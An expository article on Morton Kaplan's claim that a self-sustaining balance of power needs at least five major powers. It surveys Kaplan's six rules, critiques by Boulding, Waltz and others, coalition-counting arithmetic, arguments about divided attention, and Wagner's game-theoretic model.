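# The five-actor rule and the minimum number of powers for a self-sustaining balance of power

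## What a balance of power is and where the number five comes from

In international relations, a balance of power is a system of independent actors, usually states, in which efforts to stop any actor from dominating keep all the main actors in existence. The great powers of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe are the standard example, and historians have also applied the idea to the city-states of ancient Greece and Renaissance Italy. In 1957 the American political scientist Morton Kaplan built an abstract model in which a balance of power has at least five essential actors, his term for major powers whose strength and alignment matter to the whole system. This claim is the five-actor rule. Other writers have put the minimum at three or even two.

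### Basic terms

The phrase "balance of power" is much older than any theory about it. The first article of the treaty that the European powers signed in Paris in May 1814 referred to a "real and permanent Balance of Power" in Europe, and in 1864 the British prime minister Lord Palmerston explained the doctrine as a common interest in preventing any one nation from growing strong enough to endanger the rest. Campbell and Burns, in *Balance of Power*, complain that people use the term both for a condition toward which international life tends and for one that statesmen ought to protect. Stanley Hoffmann, in an encyclopedia article also titled "Balance of Power", separates the policy of a state that tries to prevent any state from becoming predominant from the system of relations that curbs the ambitions of the chief rivals. Kaplan's number concerns the system, which may not exist even when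 a single state follows the policy.

The actors in a balance of power have no authority above them. Campbell and Burns compare the international balance with the checks and balances inside the United States government, where Congress, the president and the courts all draw their powers from the people, who can limit, redistribute or take back those powers. The threat of war maintained the balance among nations, and sometimes it took an actual war to restore it.

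A balance of power is self-sustaining when the actors' own interests keep it going without a higher enforcer. Theorists disagree about how far the actors must intend this result. Hoffmann thought a balance could emerge from circumstances, such as roughly equal strength and slow change in military technology, even if none of the main powers aimed for it. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of structural realism, made a stronger claim. As the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva summarizes it, the lack of a common authority inclines states to behave in ways that repeatedly produce a balance. Hegemonic-stability and power-transition theorists, who are also realists in a broad sense, disagree with him. They think international systems are naturally imbalanced, with one dominant power rising after another.

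Much of the argument about numbers depends on coalitions, groups of actors that combine their strength. A winning coalition holds more than half of the system's total power, and it is minimal if it would stop winning if any one member left. Suppose five powers hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of the total. The two strongest form a minimal winning coalition, because together they hold 55 per cent and neither can win alone. If the weakest power joins them, the coalition still wins, with 65 per cent, but it is no longer minimal, because the other two would keep their majority if the newcomer left. The powers with 25, 20 and 15 per cent also form a minimal winning coalition, even though it excludes the strongest power.

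Stability here means that every essential actor survives and none becomes dominant, not that there is peace. Hoffmann treated two kinds of war as part of the normal working of a balance. In a "stalemating" war, a coalition tries to stop an alliance of states that want to change the status quo. In an "imbalance" war, most of the major powers combine against one troublemaker, as they did against Louis XIV of France between 1688 and 1697. Stability doesn't guarantee the survival of small states either. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up all of Poland in the late eighteenth century, and the balance among the great powers continued.

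### Kaplan's model and its six rules

Kaplan presented his model in the book *System and Process in International Politics* (1957) and, in the same year, in the article *Balance of Power, Bipolarity and other Models of International Systems*, which he based on systems theory. Systems theorists pick out a few features of a whole, treat them as variables, and ask which values go together. In *Problems of Theory Building and Theory Confirmation in International Politics* (1961), Kaplan listed the main variables as the kinds of major actors, their capabilities (including military capability), their motives and goals, and their style of strategic and political action. He treated everything else, including the domestic causes of foreign policy, as background conditions outside the model.

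Treating the number of major powers as a variable was fairly new. Some years later, in *Remarks by Morton Kaplan*, Kaplan recalled textbooks that either called the international system an anarchy or applied a blanket generalization to it, such as the balance of power. He said the question of whether the number of major states affected the resort to force was "largely foreign to analysis".

Kaplan thought the number of powers mattered because a single decision can be decisive in a small group. The major powers of the nineteenth century "could be counted on one's fingers", whereas a nation contains thousands of groups and roles that press on each other, so individual decisions average out. A change in one market usually leaves the rest of an economy alone, but the loss of one important nation may destabilize the entire international system.

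The actors in Kaplan's balance-of-power model follow six "essential rules". In plain words:

1. Try to become stronger, but negotiate for gains before fighting for them.
2. Fight if the alternative is to miss a chance to become stronger.
3. Stop fighting if the alternative is to eliminate an essential actor.
4. Oppose any coalition or single actor that is moving toward dominance over the rest of the system.
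5. Constrain any actor that supports a supranational principle, meaning a creed or programme that would put some authority above the states.
6. Let a defeated or constrained essential actor back into the system as an acceptable partner, or raise some lesser actor to essential rank; treat every essential actor as a possible partner.

These actors seek gains and go to war for them when talks fail. Their ambition does not wreck the system because they habitually spare the loser and accept it back into the system afterwards. Suppose that A and B, two of five powers, defeat C. They may take a province from C or make it pay for the war. If they divide C up between them, each has more land, but only four powers remain, and neither A nor B can call on C for help when D becomes the next threat. Kaplan described the statesman's choice as one between limiting his gains to preserve his future allies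 and grabbing as much as he can at the moment.

If a war ruins C beyond recovery, the others can replace it by raising a growing lesser state to the rank of major power. The rules therefore protect the number of major powers more than they protect any particular one, which is why the model includes a number.

Flexibility of alignment matters just as much. An actor that refuses certain partners because of their religion, ideology or past conduct can join fewer coalitions when another actor tries to dominate. Hoffmann listed the same requirement for balances in general. Actors must be willing to ally with almost anyone when necessary and to drop the alliance once circumstances change.

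No authority stands above the actors to enforce the rules, so the system can sustain itself only if following them is in the actors' interest. In *Theoretical systems and political realities*, his 1958 review of Kaplan's book, the economist Kenneth Boulding objected that Kaplan had explained neither how the rules come to be accepted nor how an actor becomes "essential", though he was willing to excuse the omission at so early a stage. Kaplan himself allowed two uses of the model. It yields predictions if one assumes that states have the motives the model gives them. If one leaves the motives open, it is a set of instructions for states that want certain results. In 1961 he still considered it an open question whether a system of "power-mad" dictatorships would rationally be forced to adopt the rules. If it would, the balance would be self-sustaining in a strong sense, since even the greediest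 actors would keep it going. Otherwise, it would depend on a political culture of restraint, which the actors might lose.

Kaplan's model also makes only general predictions. He used it to predict that alliances would be short-lived and would follow current interests, with members changing sides as they did around the Congress of Vienna, where the European powers settled the continent's affairs after the wars against Napoleon. He did not claim to predict which states would join which alliance, or that the right alliance would form in any particular case. He did predict that if something outside the model persistently interferes with the shifting of alliances, other features of the system will change too, such as the number of essential actors or the limits on war aims.

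### The other five systems

The balance of power is one of six types of international system in Kaplan's book, and the only one for which he needed a sizeable group of independent major powers. Boulding gives a plain account of the others:

- In the loose bipolar system, two actors have grown far larger than the rest, most of which gather around them in loose blocs. Boulding thought that the world of 1958 roughly fitted this type.
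- In the tight bipolar system the neutral states have disappeared and practically only the two blocs remain.
- In the universal system, an organization like the United Nations is strong enough to prevent war among the states, which keep their separate identities and go on jockeying for position.
- In the hierarchical system that organization has absorbed the states almost entirely, so that in effect one nation is left.
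- In the unit veto system, weapons exist with which any actor, however small, can destroy any other, so that mutual deterrence does the work that shifting alliances do in a balance of power.

Boulding noticed that Kaplan's first five types, starting with the balance of power, form a rough progression toward fewer and larger units. He compared them to the economist's types of market, which run from competition among many firms through duopoly to monopoly. This led to his most serious criticism. Economists explain the number of firms in a market partly by the size at which a firm becomes too big to run well, but Kaplan did not explain what determines the size of a nation. Boulding thought such an explanation should have been "the cornerstone of the whole edifice". If large states are hard to hold together, there will be several moderate-sized ones and a balance of power is likely. Better communications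 make larger states workable, so the number of independent powers falls, perhaps to two and eventually to one.

Boulding's argument poses a difficulty for anyone who wants to use the five-actor rule as a guide. Kaplan's rules can slow the loss of powers through war, since victors spare the defeated. But Boulding describes economic and organizational forces that also work in peacetime, and sparing a rival does nothing to counter them. A system might obey all six rules and still fall below five major powers because the scale needed to be one had increased.

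### What the five-actor rule claims

In a 1961 footnote, Kaplan wrote that "a system of at least five essential actors goes along with the essential rules", which is more careful than the short form of the rule. He called this a regularity of his "balance of power" model and put it beside three others: that 2 is the first integer greater than 1, that winter follows fall in temperate climates, and that the candidate with a majority of the votes takes office.

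The footnote gives five as a lower limit and no upper limit. Only essential actors count toward the five, so any number of small states may exist alongside them. Kaplan's claim is about a model, and he did not report that he had counted the powers in historical systems and found that those with four collapsed.

"Goes along with" is vaguer. It could mean that four actors would stop following the rules because the rules would no longer be in their interest. It could also mean that four actors might follow the rules for a while, but a single accident could reduce the system to two or three. On either reading, having at least five actors is necessary but not sufficient for stability, because five powers would still break the rules if they refused to ally across ideological lines or destroyed the states they defeated.

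Five is also a minimum rather than the normal size. Boulding, summarizing the same book, wrote of a small group of roughly equal states, for which "six or seven seems a typical number". The two figures are compatible, because a system that has to survive the occasional loss of a member is better off starting with more than five.

### A heuristic, not a theorem

Kaplan's book has a part on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, but he did not derive the number five from it. To prove that states which follow the rules will go on following them, one must show that the rules form an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Kaplan wrote that he had traced the process leading to equilibrium only "heuristically", that is, by plausible reasoning without proof, and that "no game model yet exists" from which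 the conclusion could be derived. The number five is part of that unproved model, so it is an informed guess about where the reasoning leads.

The obstacle was partly that a computer would have had to work through every strategy and counterstrategy for every possible division of the spoils, which was beyond the machines of 1961. Kaplan and two colleagues, Arthur Burns and Richard Quandt, therefore designed a simplified table game for human players, which they discussed in *Theoretical analysis of the "balance of power"* (1960). They expected players to discard the least promising moves by common sense and repeated play to weed out the remaining bad ones. Experimenters could vary the number of players, their military strength and the reward for seeking dominance, so in principle they could have tested the threshold of five directly. But Kaplan called the game only a substitute for a proper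 solution, and nobody had yet used it systematically.

Kaplan also considered the possibility that no solution existed, either because there was no best set of strategies or because some player might, at a lucky moment, have a winning move that the others could not answer. He saw that a real balance could still last, but the explanation would then be that statesmen did not know about the winning move or that custom kept them from using it. The five-actor rule would be a weak safeguard in that case, since it would hold only while the players did not use their best moves.

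Historical evidence could not easily make up for the missing proof. An economist can compare many markets that exist at the same time, but a student of international systems has to compare different periods, between which many things change at once. National strength also has no unit of measurement like money. Kaplan's example of the resulting vagueness was Britain in the 1930s, which increased its capabilities under Stanley Baldwin and took some steps against Germany under Neville Chamberlain, but did too little in both cases. The theory had no criterion for deciding whether this counted as following the rules. Kaplan warned that the theory could therefore "be fudged to explain almost any set of facts".

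The word "essential" carries the same risk. Boulding remarked that eighteenth-century Poland "clearly did not make the club", a reasonable judgement about a state that its neighbours were able to carve up. But if the only evidence that a state was not essential is that the others destroyed it, then no balance of power can ever lose an essential actor, and the model cannot be proved wrong. Testing the five-actor rule requires deciding which powers are essential before seeing which survive.

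### Lower minimums

Most of the disagreement with Kaplan's number comes from writers who asked a less demanding question. Hoffmann wrote that a balance of power may exist whenever there are at least two major actors, meaning a distribution of strength or the success of one rival in holding off the other. He required more than two for a balance-of-power system, and he thought two-power arrangements much less stable because a sudden advance by either side could end the equilibrium. *International Subsystems* contrasts Waltz's view that two dominant powers can guarantee stability with Kaplan's view that systems with several powers are steadier. Waltz based his view on the relative peace of the Cold War since 1945. Kaplan's rules allow frequent war as long as the major powers survive it, so the two men were partly measuring different things.

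Campbell and Burns are closer to Kaplan. They hold that a balance needs at least three parties to work, so that any two can overpower the third if it becomes too threatening, and that more than three is better. They reject a balance of two because it demands vigilance and military preparation that nations cannot sustain indefinitely. Their argument shows that a threatened state needs a possible ally, which requires at least three powers, but it does not show that all three will survive. If any two can overpower the third when it threatens them, they can also do so when it does not, and then only the rule against eliminating an essential actor prevents them from dividing it.

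## How the number of possible alliances grows with the number of powers

Three powers are enough to give a threatened state a possible ally, so Kaplan's higher figure needs another reason. Kaplan gave none in his 1961 article, and Boulding did not say where his "six or seven" came from either.

The 1961 article does contain part of an argument, since Kaplan expected the number of essential actors to change if something kept alliances from shifting. Alliances can shift only if there are several to choose from, which depends on the number of powers. So shifting alliances may keep the powers in existence, and having enough powers may in turn allow alliances to shift. Kaplan did not develop the second point. He asked how far the case for balancing depends on the number of nations and their military strength, but left the question open.

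Simple counting goes some way towards an answer. The figures below are plain arithmetic and come from neither Kaplan nor Boulding.

### Counting with equal powers

Suppose that all the powers are equally strong, that any of them may ally with any other, and that in a general war every power joins one of two sides. Each of the n powers then has two choices, which gives 2^n arrangements. Swapping the two sides makes no difference, so only half of these are distinct, and one of those puts every power on the same side. That leaves 2^(n−1) − 1 two-sided splits. Three powers can split in three ways, each with one power facing the other two.

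Among equal powers, a minimal winning coalition is the smallest possible majority, which is two members out of three, three out of four or five, and four out of six. Five powers can form ten such coalitions.

| Powers | Two-sided splits | Even splits | Size of a minimal winning coalition | Minimal winning coalitions | Powers left outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
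| 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| 6 | 31 | 10 | 4 | 15 | 2 |

The coalition in the two-power row is a formality, since it contains both powers and has nobody to oppose.

The number of ways to split the powers into two sides slightly more than doubles with each extra power, with no special change at five. This smooth growth fits Boulding's comparison with markets, in which a balance with many actors gradually becomes one with few. The number of pairs of powers, which matters for a separate argument about everyday dealings between states, grows more slowly, from 1 with two powers to 15 with six.

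The number of minimal winning coalitions grows less evenly. A fourth power adds only one, because the smallest majority rises from two members to three. A fifth power adds six, because three members are still enough for a majority. If the five-actor rule has an arithmetical basis, it is probably this jump.

### Replacing an ally who leaves

Suppose that A, B and C, three of five equal powers, have allied against D, and then C leaves. A and B need one more member for a majority and can turn to either D or E. In a system of four, D is the only power outside the same alliance, so only D could replace C. In a system of three, the alliance would consist of A and B, and if B left, A could turn only to C. Five is therefore the smallest number of powers that allows a choice of two replacements.

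Two possible replacements for a lost ally are much better than one, because an alliance usually exists to contain another power. If A and B lose C in a four-power system, the only replacement is D, the power they were trying to contain, so they can regain their majority only by making terms with it. If there is a fifth power, E, they can ask it to join them instead.

The same problem arises when a threatened power first looks for help. If D threatens A in a system of four, A can build a majority against D only by recruiting both B and C, so either can prevent this by refusing. In a system of five, A needs only two of B, C and E, so it can still build a majority if one refuses, perhaps because D has bought it off. Five is the smallest number of powers at which A can do without one of its potential allies.

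A spare power probably also reduces what a new ally can demand for joining. If only one power can restore the majority, it can demand a great deal, but if two can, each has to consider that the other may settle for less. C also gains less by threatening to leave when its partners have another possible ally.

However, this result depends on asking for two replacements. Leaving k replacements takes 2k + 1 equal powers, so one replacement requires three powers, two require five and three require seven. A reader who suspects that D and E are already partners could reasonably insist on seven. The case for five allows for exactly one unwilling power, and the arithmetic does not show that one is the right number.

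Five equal powers are also worse than four in one respect, because a power that deserts its allies may join the other side and give it the majority. If A, B and C face D and E, and C changes sides, A and B are left facing three powers. Among four, the same desertion turns three against one into two against two, so neither side has a majority. A single change of sides can likewise reverse the result among three equal powers, but can only produce a deadlock among six.

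### Losing a power

When five powers become four, the number of minimal winning coalitions falls from ten to four, and an alliance that loses a member has only one possible replacement. Going from four powers to three changes little by these measures, since three minimal winning coalitions remain and there is still one possible replacement. Going from three to two ends alliance politics, because neither remaining power has a third party to recruit.

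This may explain Boulding's typical number. A system of six equal powers can lose one and still leave a choice of two replacements, and a system of seven can lose two. A system that begins with five no longer offers that choice once it loses a power.

The counts for a smaller system apply only if the survivors are still equal, but the victors may take the loser's strength. If A and B defeat C and divide it equally, they each hold 30 per cent of the total, while D and E still hold 20 per cent each. Only three minimal winning coalitions remain: A with B, A with D and E, and B with D and E. A and D together hold exactly half, which is not a majority. Although A's strength has grown by half, it can now join only two minimal winning coalitions instead of six. Whether A is worse off depends on how far it can trust B, the only power with which it can form a two-member majority.

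Kaplan's rule against eliminating an essential actor therefore preserves more than the defeated power. It also preserves the value of the bystanders as allies.

### Odd numbers and swing powers

Another possible explanation is that five is an odd number. Five equal powers cannot divide evenly, whereas four can form two opposing pairs. If A and B face C and D in a system of five, E decides the outcome by joining one of the pairs, so both sides have to compete for the support of this swing power. Each of the five powers can be the swing power in three alignments, because the other four can pair off in three ways.

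Three powers meet the same condition, because C can decide between A and B if they are at odds. Oddness therefore cannot explain why the minimum should be five. It would also imply that a system of six is worse than a system of three, which is hard to reconcile with Boulding's typical number.

The two systems differ in what happens after the swing power chooses a side. In a system of three, if C joins A, B faces twice its own strength without an ally. In a system of five, E's choice leaves three powers facing two, and the two are still allied. The narrower margin makes it harder for the winners to destroy any power, which is some reason to prefer five powers to three. There is a similar reason to prefer seven to five, because the smallest majority would then be four against three.

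It is also doubtful that a swing power makes a system more stable. When an odd number of equal powers take sides, one side is always stronger, and the weaker side's survival depends on restraint among the winners. E has a motive for restraint, because if it helps A and B crush C and D, it will be alone with two partners who no longer need it. Four equal powers in two opposing pairs have a simpler protection, since neither pair is strong enough to dominate until one grows faster than the other or a power changes sides.

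### What the counts assume

Five unequal powers may have fewer choices than five equal ones. If they hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of the total, there are six minimal winning coalitions instead of ten. They can also deadlock despite their odd number, because the powers with 30 and 20 per cent together hold as much as the other three.

The powers must also be free to choose their partners. If A and B refuse to ally with each other, the ten minimal winning coalitions among five equal powers fall to seven. If A and B instead always act together, only four remain, as many as in a system of four equal powers. If C and D also become inseparable, the system has three independent units, the two pairs and E. Any two of these units have a majority, so the possible coalitions are the same as among three equal powers, although the system still contains five states. Applying the five-actor rule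 therefore means counting independent decisions about alignment, so two states that never separate count as one.

The assumption that every power takes sides is less realistic. If powers may stay neutral, the number of possible line-ups rises from three to six in a system of three and from 15 to 90 in a system of five. In a system of five, two powers can then overwhelm a third while the other two stay neutral, even though the attackers hold only 40 per cent of the system's strength. If only one power stays neutral, the other four can split evenly, so the advantage of an odd number disappears.

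Neutrality can be a deliberate choice even in a very small system. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, modelled three agents who share power inside an authoritarian state. They found that two may fight while the third stays out, and that two may ally even though both foresee turning on each other after they win. Such an alliance counts in the table as one more possible majority, but it gives its members very little security.

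Counting possible alliances does not distinguish those formed to protect a threatened power from those formed to rob one. Five powers can form ten minimal winning coalitions of three, and each could either stop an aggressor or attack the other two powers. A larger number of possible alliances makes the system safer only if the powers have reasons to use them defensively, which the count does not show. Wagner, in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, modelled the powers' choices as a game and concluded that systems of two to five actors can all be stable, and that in one well-defined sense the most stable number is three.

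## Interaction opportunities and divided attention

Counting coalitions leaves out the ordinary dealings between powers, most of which have nothing to do with winning a war. Deutsch and Singer (1964) based their case for a larger number of powers on those dealings in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*. They expected wars to become rarer and less intense as a system moved from two powers towards many.

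Deutsch and Singer also defined stability more strictly than Kaplan's rules require. They defined a system's stability as the probability that it would keep its essential characteristics, with no nation dominant, most members surviving and no large-scale war. A single nation's stability was the probability that it would stay independent and keep its territory without having to fight for its survival. By these definitions, a general war is a failure even if every major power survives it, but the loss of a member or two need not be. Evidence about how often wars break out therefore bears directly on their claim and only indirectly on Kaplan's.

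### Pairs of powers and cross-cutting ties

Each possible relation between two powers is an interaction opportunity. In a system of N powers, each can deal with N − 1 others, and because every relation involves two powers, the total is N(N − 1)/2. Systems of two, three, four, five and six powers therefore have 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 opportunities. A newcomer adds one relation with every power already there, so the fifth power adds four and the sixth adds five. The total grows faster than the number of powers, but it follows the same pattern at five as at any other number.

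The extra relations matter because they can cut across one another. As Wayman summarizes the reasoning in *Bipolarity and War*, every dispute in a world of two camps sets the same sides against each other, and each side comes to regard the other as the enemy. Among several powers, an enemy on one issue may be an ally on another. Egypt and Saudi Arabia, for instance, fought each other in Yemen in the 1960s, but their shared hostility to Israel gave them a reason to limit the conflict.

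Every quarrelling pair also has N − 2 outsiders, or none in a system of two, one in a system of three and three in a system of five. According to Wayman, outsiders can offer a neutral place to meet, as France did in 1968 for the United States and North Vietnam. They can also propose terms that neither side would accept from its enemy, and occasionally they arbitrate the dispute.

Cross-cutting ties can also spread conflict. A state under pressure in one dispute may inflame another to split the coalition against it. Wayman gives the example of the Soviet Union, which faced Arab distaste for communism and won favour with the more militant Arabs by arming them against Israel. The number of pairs of states does not determine whether these ties will calm a dispute or worsen it, or even whether they exist. Several major powers fought in the Second World War, but almost all of them belonged to one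 of two hostile coalitions, which left few friendships between the two sides.

### Shares of attention

Deutsch and Singer also treated a government's attention as a limited resource, since its ministers and diplomats can follow only so much at once. If a state must devote some minimum share of its foreign attention to a rival before it will move towards armed conflict, fewer quarrels reach that minimum as the number of powers grows, because the share available for any one rival shrinks.

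The number of powers needed to prevent serious quarrels depends on the minimum share of a government's attention that such a quarrel requires. A power that divides its attention evenly gives each of the others 1/(N − 1) of it, which is 100 per cent with one rival and 50, 33, 25 and 20 per cent in systems of three, four, five and six powers. If a serious quarrel requires 40 per cent, four powers are enough to prevent it. At 30 per cent five are needed, at 22 per cent six, and at 15 per cent eight. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Deutsch and Singer. The five-actor rule follows only if the minimum lies between a quarter and a third, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

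Governments do not spread their attention evenly, however. If A, one of five powers, gives 70 per cent of its attention to B and 10 per cent to each of the other three, and B does the same with A, the two face each other much as they would if they were the only two powers. A crisis with B will also pull A's ministers away from everything else, so a low share of attention for B last year may show only that there was no crisis. The argument from divided attention is more convincing for minor quarrels, which a busy government may never take up.

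### Arms races

Deutsch and Singer argued that divided attention should also slow arms races of the kind the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described with equations. In his model, each side adds weapons in proportion to the other's arsenal and holds back in proportion to the burden of its own. If r is the strength of the reaction and a is the strength of the restraint, a race between two equal powers levels off when r is smaller than a and accelerates without limit when r is larger.

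If each power divides its reaction equally among its N − 1 rivals, it responds to each with strength r/(N − 1). With the invented values r = 1.5 and a = 1, two powers race without limit. In a system of three, A and B react to each other with a strength of 0.75, which is less than a, so their race settles down as long as C's arsenal stays the same.

This protection disappears if C starts arming as well. Each power then faces two growing arsenals and reacts to each with a strength of 0.75, which adds up to 1.5 again. The result is the same for any number of powers, because N − 1 reactions of r/(N − 1) add up to r. Divided attention can therefore stop a race between two powers, but not a general one. Third powers often have reason to join in, since most weapons that A buys against B would also work against C.

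### Expected wars

Adding powers creates more pairs that could go to war, but divided attention may make each pair less likely to fight. Let k be the expected number of wars over some long period in a world of two powers. Five powers form ten pairs, so each pair would have to average k/10 wars over the same period to keep the total at k. With three powers the figure is k/3, and with six it is k/15.

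If a pair's risk of war is proportional to its share of attention, the risk is k/(N − 1). Multiplying by the N(N − 1)/2 pairs gives kN/2 expected wars, which rises with every new power. If the risk is proportional to the square of the share, it is k/(N − 1)², and the total is kN/(2(N − 1)), which falls as N grows. These totals come from assumed risks, not from historical data or results that Deutsch and Singer reported.

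| Powers | Pairs | Even share of attention | Expected wars if risk follows the share | Expected wars if risk follows the square of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | k | k |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5k | 0.75k |
| 4 | 6 | 33% | 2k | 0.67k |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5k | 0.63k |
| 6 | 15 | 20% | 3k | 0.6k |

The better assumption depends on whether one government or two must be absorbed in a quarrel before it becomes a war. If one determined attacker is enough, only the attacker's share of attention matters, and adding powers leads to more wars. If war comes from two governments provoking each other, both shares matter. Multiplying them gives the square of the share, and adding powers then leads to fewer wars. The simple share fits a surprise attack better, and the square fits an escalating crisis.

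Even the square gives little support to a minimum of five. Expected wars fall by 0.4k between two powers and six, and the third power accounts for 0.25k of that. The fifth lowers the total by only about 0.04k, and no number of powers can bring it below 0.5k. The step from two powers to three is hard to check against history. Motin, who has studied systems with exactly three great powers, considers clear cases rare and knows of none in the modern era.

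Adding powers can affect a single power's risk of war differently from the system's. Each power belongs to N − 1 pairs, so if a pair's risk is proportional to the simple share, each power can expect k wars however many powers there are, and wars become more common in the system only because there are more powers to fight them. If the risk is proportional to the square of the share, each power can expect k/(N − 1) wars, or k/4 in a system of five.

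There is some historical evidence for a rising total. *International Subsystems* compared regional systems in Europe, Asia and Hawaii by factor analysis, a statistical method that groups measures which rise and fall together. Multipolarity, system size and the incidence of war fell into one group. That fits the simple share, but it is weak evidence because size is in the same group, so the additional wars may come from having more states of every kind rather than more great powers. In the largest analysis, the codes for polarity itself carried no significant weight.

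### The long run

Deutsch and Singer's model implied that even a multipolar system whose members follow balance-of-power rules eventually destroys itself, although they expected a system of two tight blocs to be much less stable in both the short and the long run. One of their notes refers to the Italian city-states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527.

A system can decline even if it is safe in most years. Suppose, for illustration, that each decade brings a one-in-ten chance of losing a power for good, and that no new powers appear. A system of three would take a century on average to fall to two, and a system of five would take three centuries. Extra powers delay the decline but do not prevent it. Kaplan's remedy of promoting a lesser state works only if suitable states keep appearing, and in Italy too few did.

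Deutsch and Singer drew a modest practical hope from this. If governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons, the change from the two-bloc world of the early 1950s to one with several powers might give humanity time to find a more dependable basis for order. They leave any radical change in the number or effectiveness of weapons out of the argument.

### Waltz's objection

Waltz, writing in the same year, agreed that additional powers divide each government's attention but thought this made war more likely because, by Wayman's account, divided attention leads to miscalculation. A government watching four rivals knows less about each than a government watching one. It may overlook a mobilization or wrongly assume that a third power will stay neutral. Every interaction opportunity is also an opportunity for friction, since states that have no dealings with each other have little to fight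 about.

Waltz added that two dominant powers can restrain their allies, as the United States restrained Britain and France when they seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Powers that depend on their allies find this harder. Wayman illustrates the danger with the fifth-century BC war between Athens and Sparta. Athens could not let Corinth gain the navy of its friend Corcyra, and Sparta could not let Corinth, its own ally, be defeated. A dispute between two lesser cities therefore drew in the two leading ones, although statesmen on both sides tried to arrange arbitration.

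Bargaining theory gives Waltz some further support. War is costly, so in the standard model two states can always find a settlement that both prefer to fighting, unless one is hiding something or neither can trust the other to keep its word. Gallop (2016), in *More Dangerous Than Dyads*, showed that this conclusion depends on having exactly two states. When three bargain, war can be an equilibrium even if none of them is hiding anything and all keep their word. Such a war involves no miscalculation, so the result supports Waltz's conclusion but not his explanation. It also casts doubt on any sum that treats each pair of powers separately, including the table of expected wars.

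The main reply to Waltz is that uncertainty makes governments careful. A state that does not know whether it would face one enemy or three has good reason not to attack. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) reports a statistical study that found such an effect after controlling for distance, type of government, rivalry, existing alliances and shared borders. When uncertainty in the system rose from its 10th to its 90th percentile, the probability of conflict fell from 15.6 to 9.7 per cent. The size of the effect varied from model to model, and the study measured uncertainty, which need not rise with the number of powers. Two evenly matched states may be very unsure who would win, while five powers in two fixed and unequal blocs may have little doubt.

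The study does not fully answer Waltz's argument either, because adding powers could easily increase both caution and miscalculation. Governments become cautious when they know they have doubts, but they miscalculate because of mistakes they have not noticed.

People still argue about what the Cold War, Waltz's main evidence, proves. The Stimson Center's policy paper *Assumption Testing* questions the belief that a new two-power contest with China offers the United States its best chance of success, which it attributes to the American victory in the last one. That victory is poor evidence of stability, because the two-power system lost one of its two essential actors when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The system failed the test of survival even though the two powers never fought each other directly.

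### Power and alignment

Wayman thought the two sides were partly arguing about different things. In his terms, a system is power bipolar when two hostile states are so much stronger than the rest that they can defend themselves without allies. It is cluster bipolar when most or all states belong to one of two hostile groups. A system can have either property without the other. Europe had both in the early 1950s. By the early 1970s the two superpowers still dominated it militarily, but trade and looser alliances had begun to connect the blocs.

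He tested both properties against major-power wars from 1816 to 1965, using the Correlates of War data that Singer had begun to collect. In both centuries, wars were smaller when power was concentrated in two states. Division into two clusters was associated with more war in the twentieth century but apparently not in the nineteenth. These are only correlations, and the two world wars must heavily influence the twentieth-century figures. But the five-actor rule concerns the number of strong powers, and there the evidence favours Waltz. The benefits that Deutsch and Singer expected come from ties between rival groups, which five powers can lose by forming two blocs.

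Rosecrance (1966), in *Bipolarity, multipolarity, and the future*, recommended a "bi-multipolar" arrangement with the advantages of both bipolar and multipolar systems. As *International Subsystems* summarizes his view, a bipolar system politicizes every issue, produces many crises and makes détente impossible. (The superpowers achieved détente within a decade.) He thought a multipolar system has fewer arms races and its members are less obsessed with any one rival, but it has more conflicts, with outcomes that are harder to predict.

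Europe in the early 1970s, as Wayman classified it, came close to this. The superpowers were too strong for their allies to drag them into a war, and the blocs had enough ties to soften their hostility. Kaplan would probably have called it a loose bipolar system, however many states were involved. If it is the best arrangement available, what matters is having enough states that are free to deal with both sides, whether or not they are great powers.

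## Game theory models of how many powers can last

Kaplan left open whether power-hungry states would rationally follow his rules. Game theorists have since studied this question by assuming that every power is greedy, expects the others to be greedy too, and thinks several moves ahead. They found that such powers often spare one another. But the number of powers that survive differs between models, and in none is five the minimum.

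How many powers can last in a model depends heavily on whether their promises are binding. Players in a cooperative game can make agreements that are enforced from outside the game, whereas players in a noncooperative game keep an agreement only while it suits them. Relations between great powers are closer to a noncooperative game, since no court can make an ally hand over the share of a conquered province that it promised.

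### Turning one attacker against another

Wagner modeled the balance of power as a noncooperative game. Each power holds a share of the total resources, R, and that share also gives it military strength. It can aim its forces at any powers it chooses. An attacker that meets no resistance gradually absorbs its victim's resources. Powers can redirect their forces, but this takes time. Wagner asked whether any equilibrium of the game would lead to a power being eliminated.

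A power with more than half of R can defeat all the others together, so every power has an urgent interest in keeping both its enemies and its allies from exceeding that share.

Suppose A has 40 per cent of R, B has 35 and C has 25. A and B attack C. C cannot hold off both, so it sends all its forces against B, and A advances unopposed. If A passes 50 per cent, it can conquer B as well as C. B will therefore turn on A before that happens, and C will join B. A foresees this and stops before it reaches 50 per cent. If C sends its forces against A instead, B advances and must stop before 50 per cent for the same reason.

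How much C keeps depends on timing. Suppose that an unopposed attacker can absorb 4 per cent of R before the others can redirect their forces. A can then safely grow from 40 to 48 and B from 35 to 47, but one more advance would carry either of them past half of R. C keeps its last 5 per cent because neither attacker can safely let the other take it. If an attacker can absorb 6 per cent at a time, A must stop at 46 and B at 47, and C keeps 7. In this example, C keeps more when conquest is faster, provided that the attackers foresee the danger.

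Wagner thought the exact dependence on timing was somewhat artificial. He cared more about the general point that allies protect their victim when they cannot stop each other from exploiting its division. He suggested the American-Soviet quarrel over the division of Germany might be an example.

Enforceable promises would remove this protection. In the example, the only partition of C that is safe for both attackers gives 10 per cent to A and 15 to B, leaving each with exactly half. Any other division gives one of them a majority. A and B could safely eliminate C if a court could enforce that partition, but without one, each must expect the other to take a little more. Wagner concluded that a greater ability to make binding agreements may make an international system less stable, contrary to much of the writing on international cooperation at the time. He also thought the political scientist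 William Riker was wrong to assume, in his 1962 theory of coalitions, that coalition agreements are enforceable.

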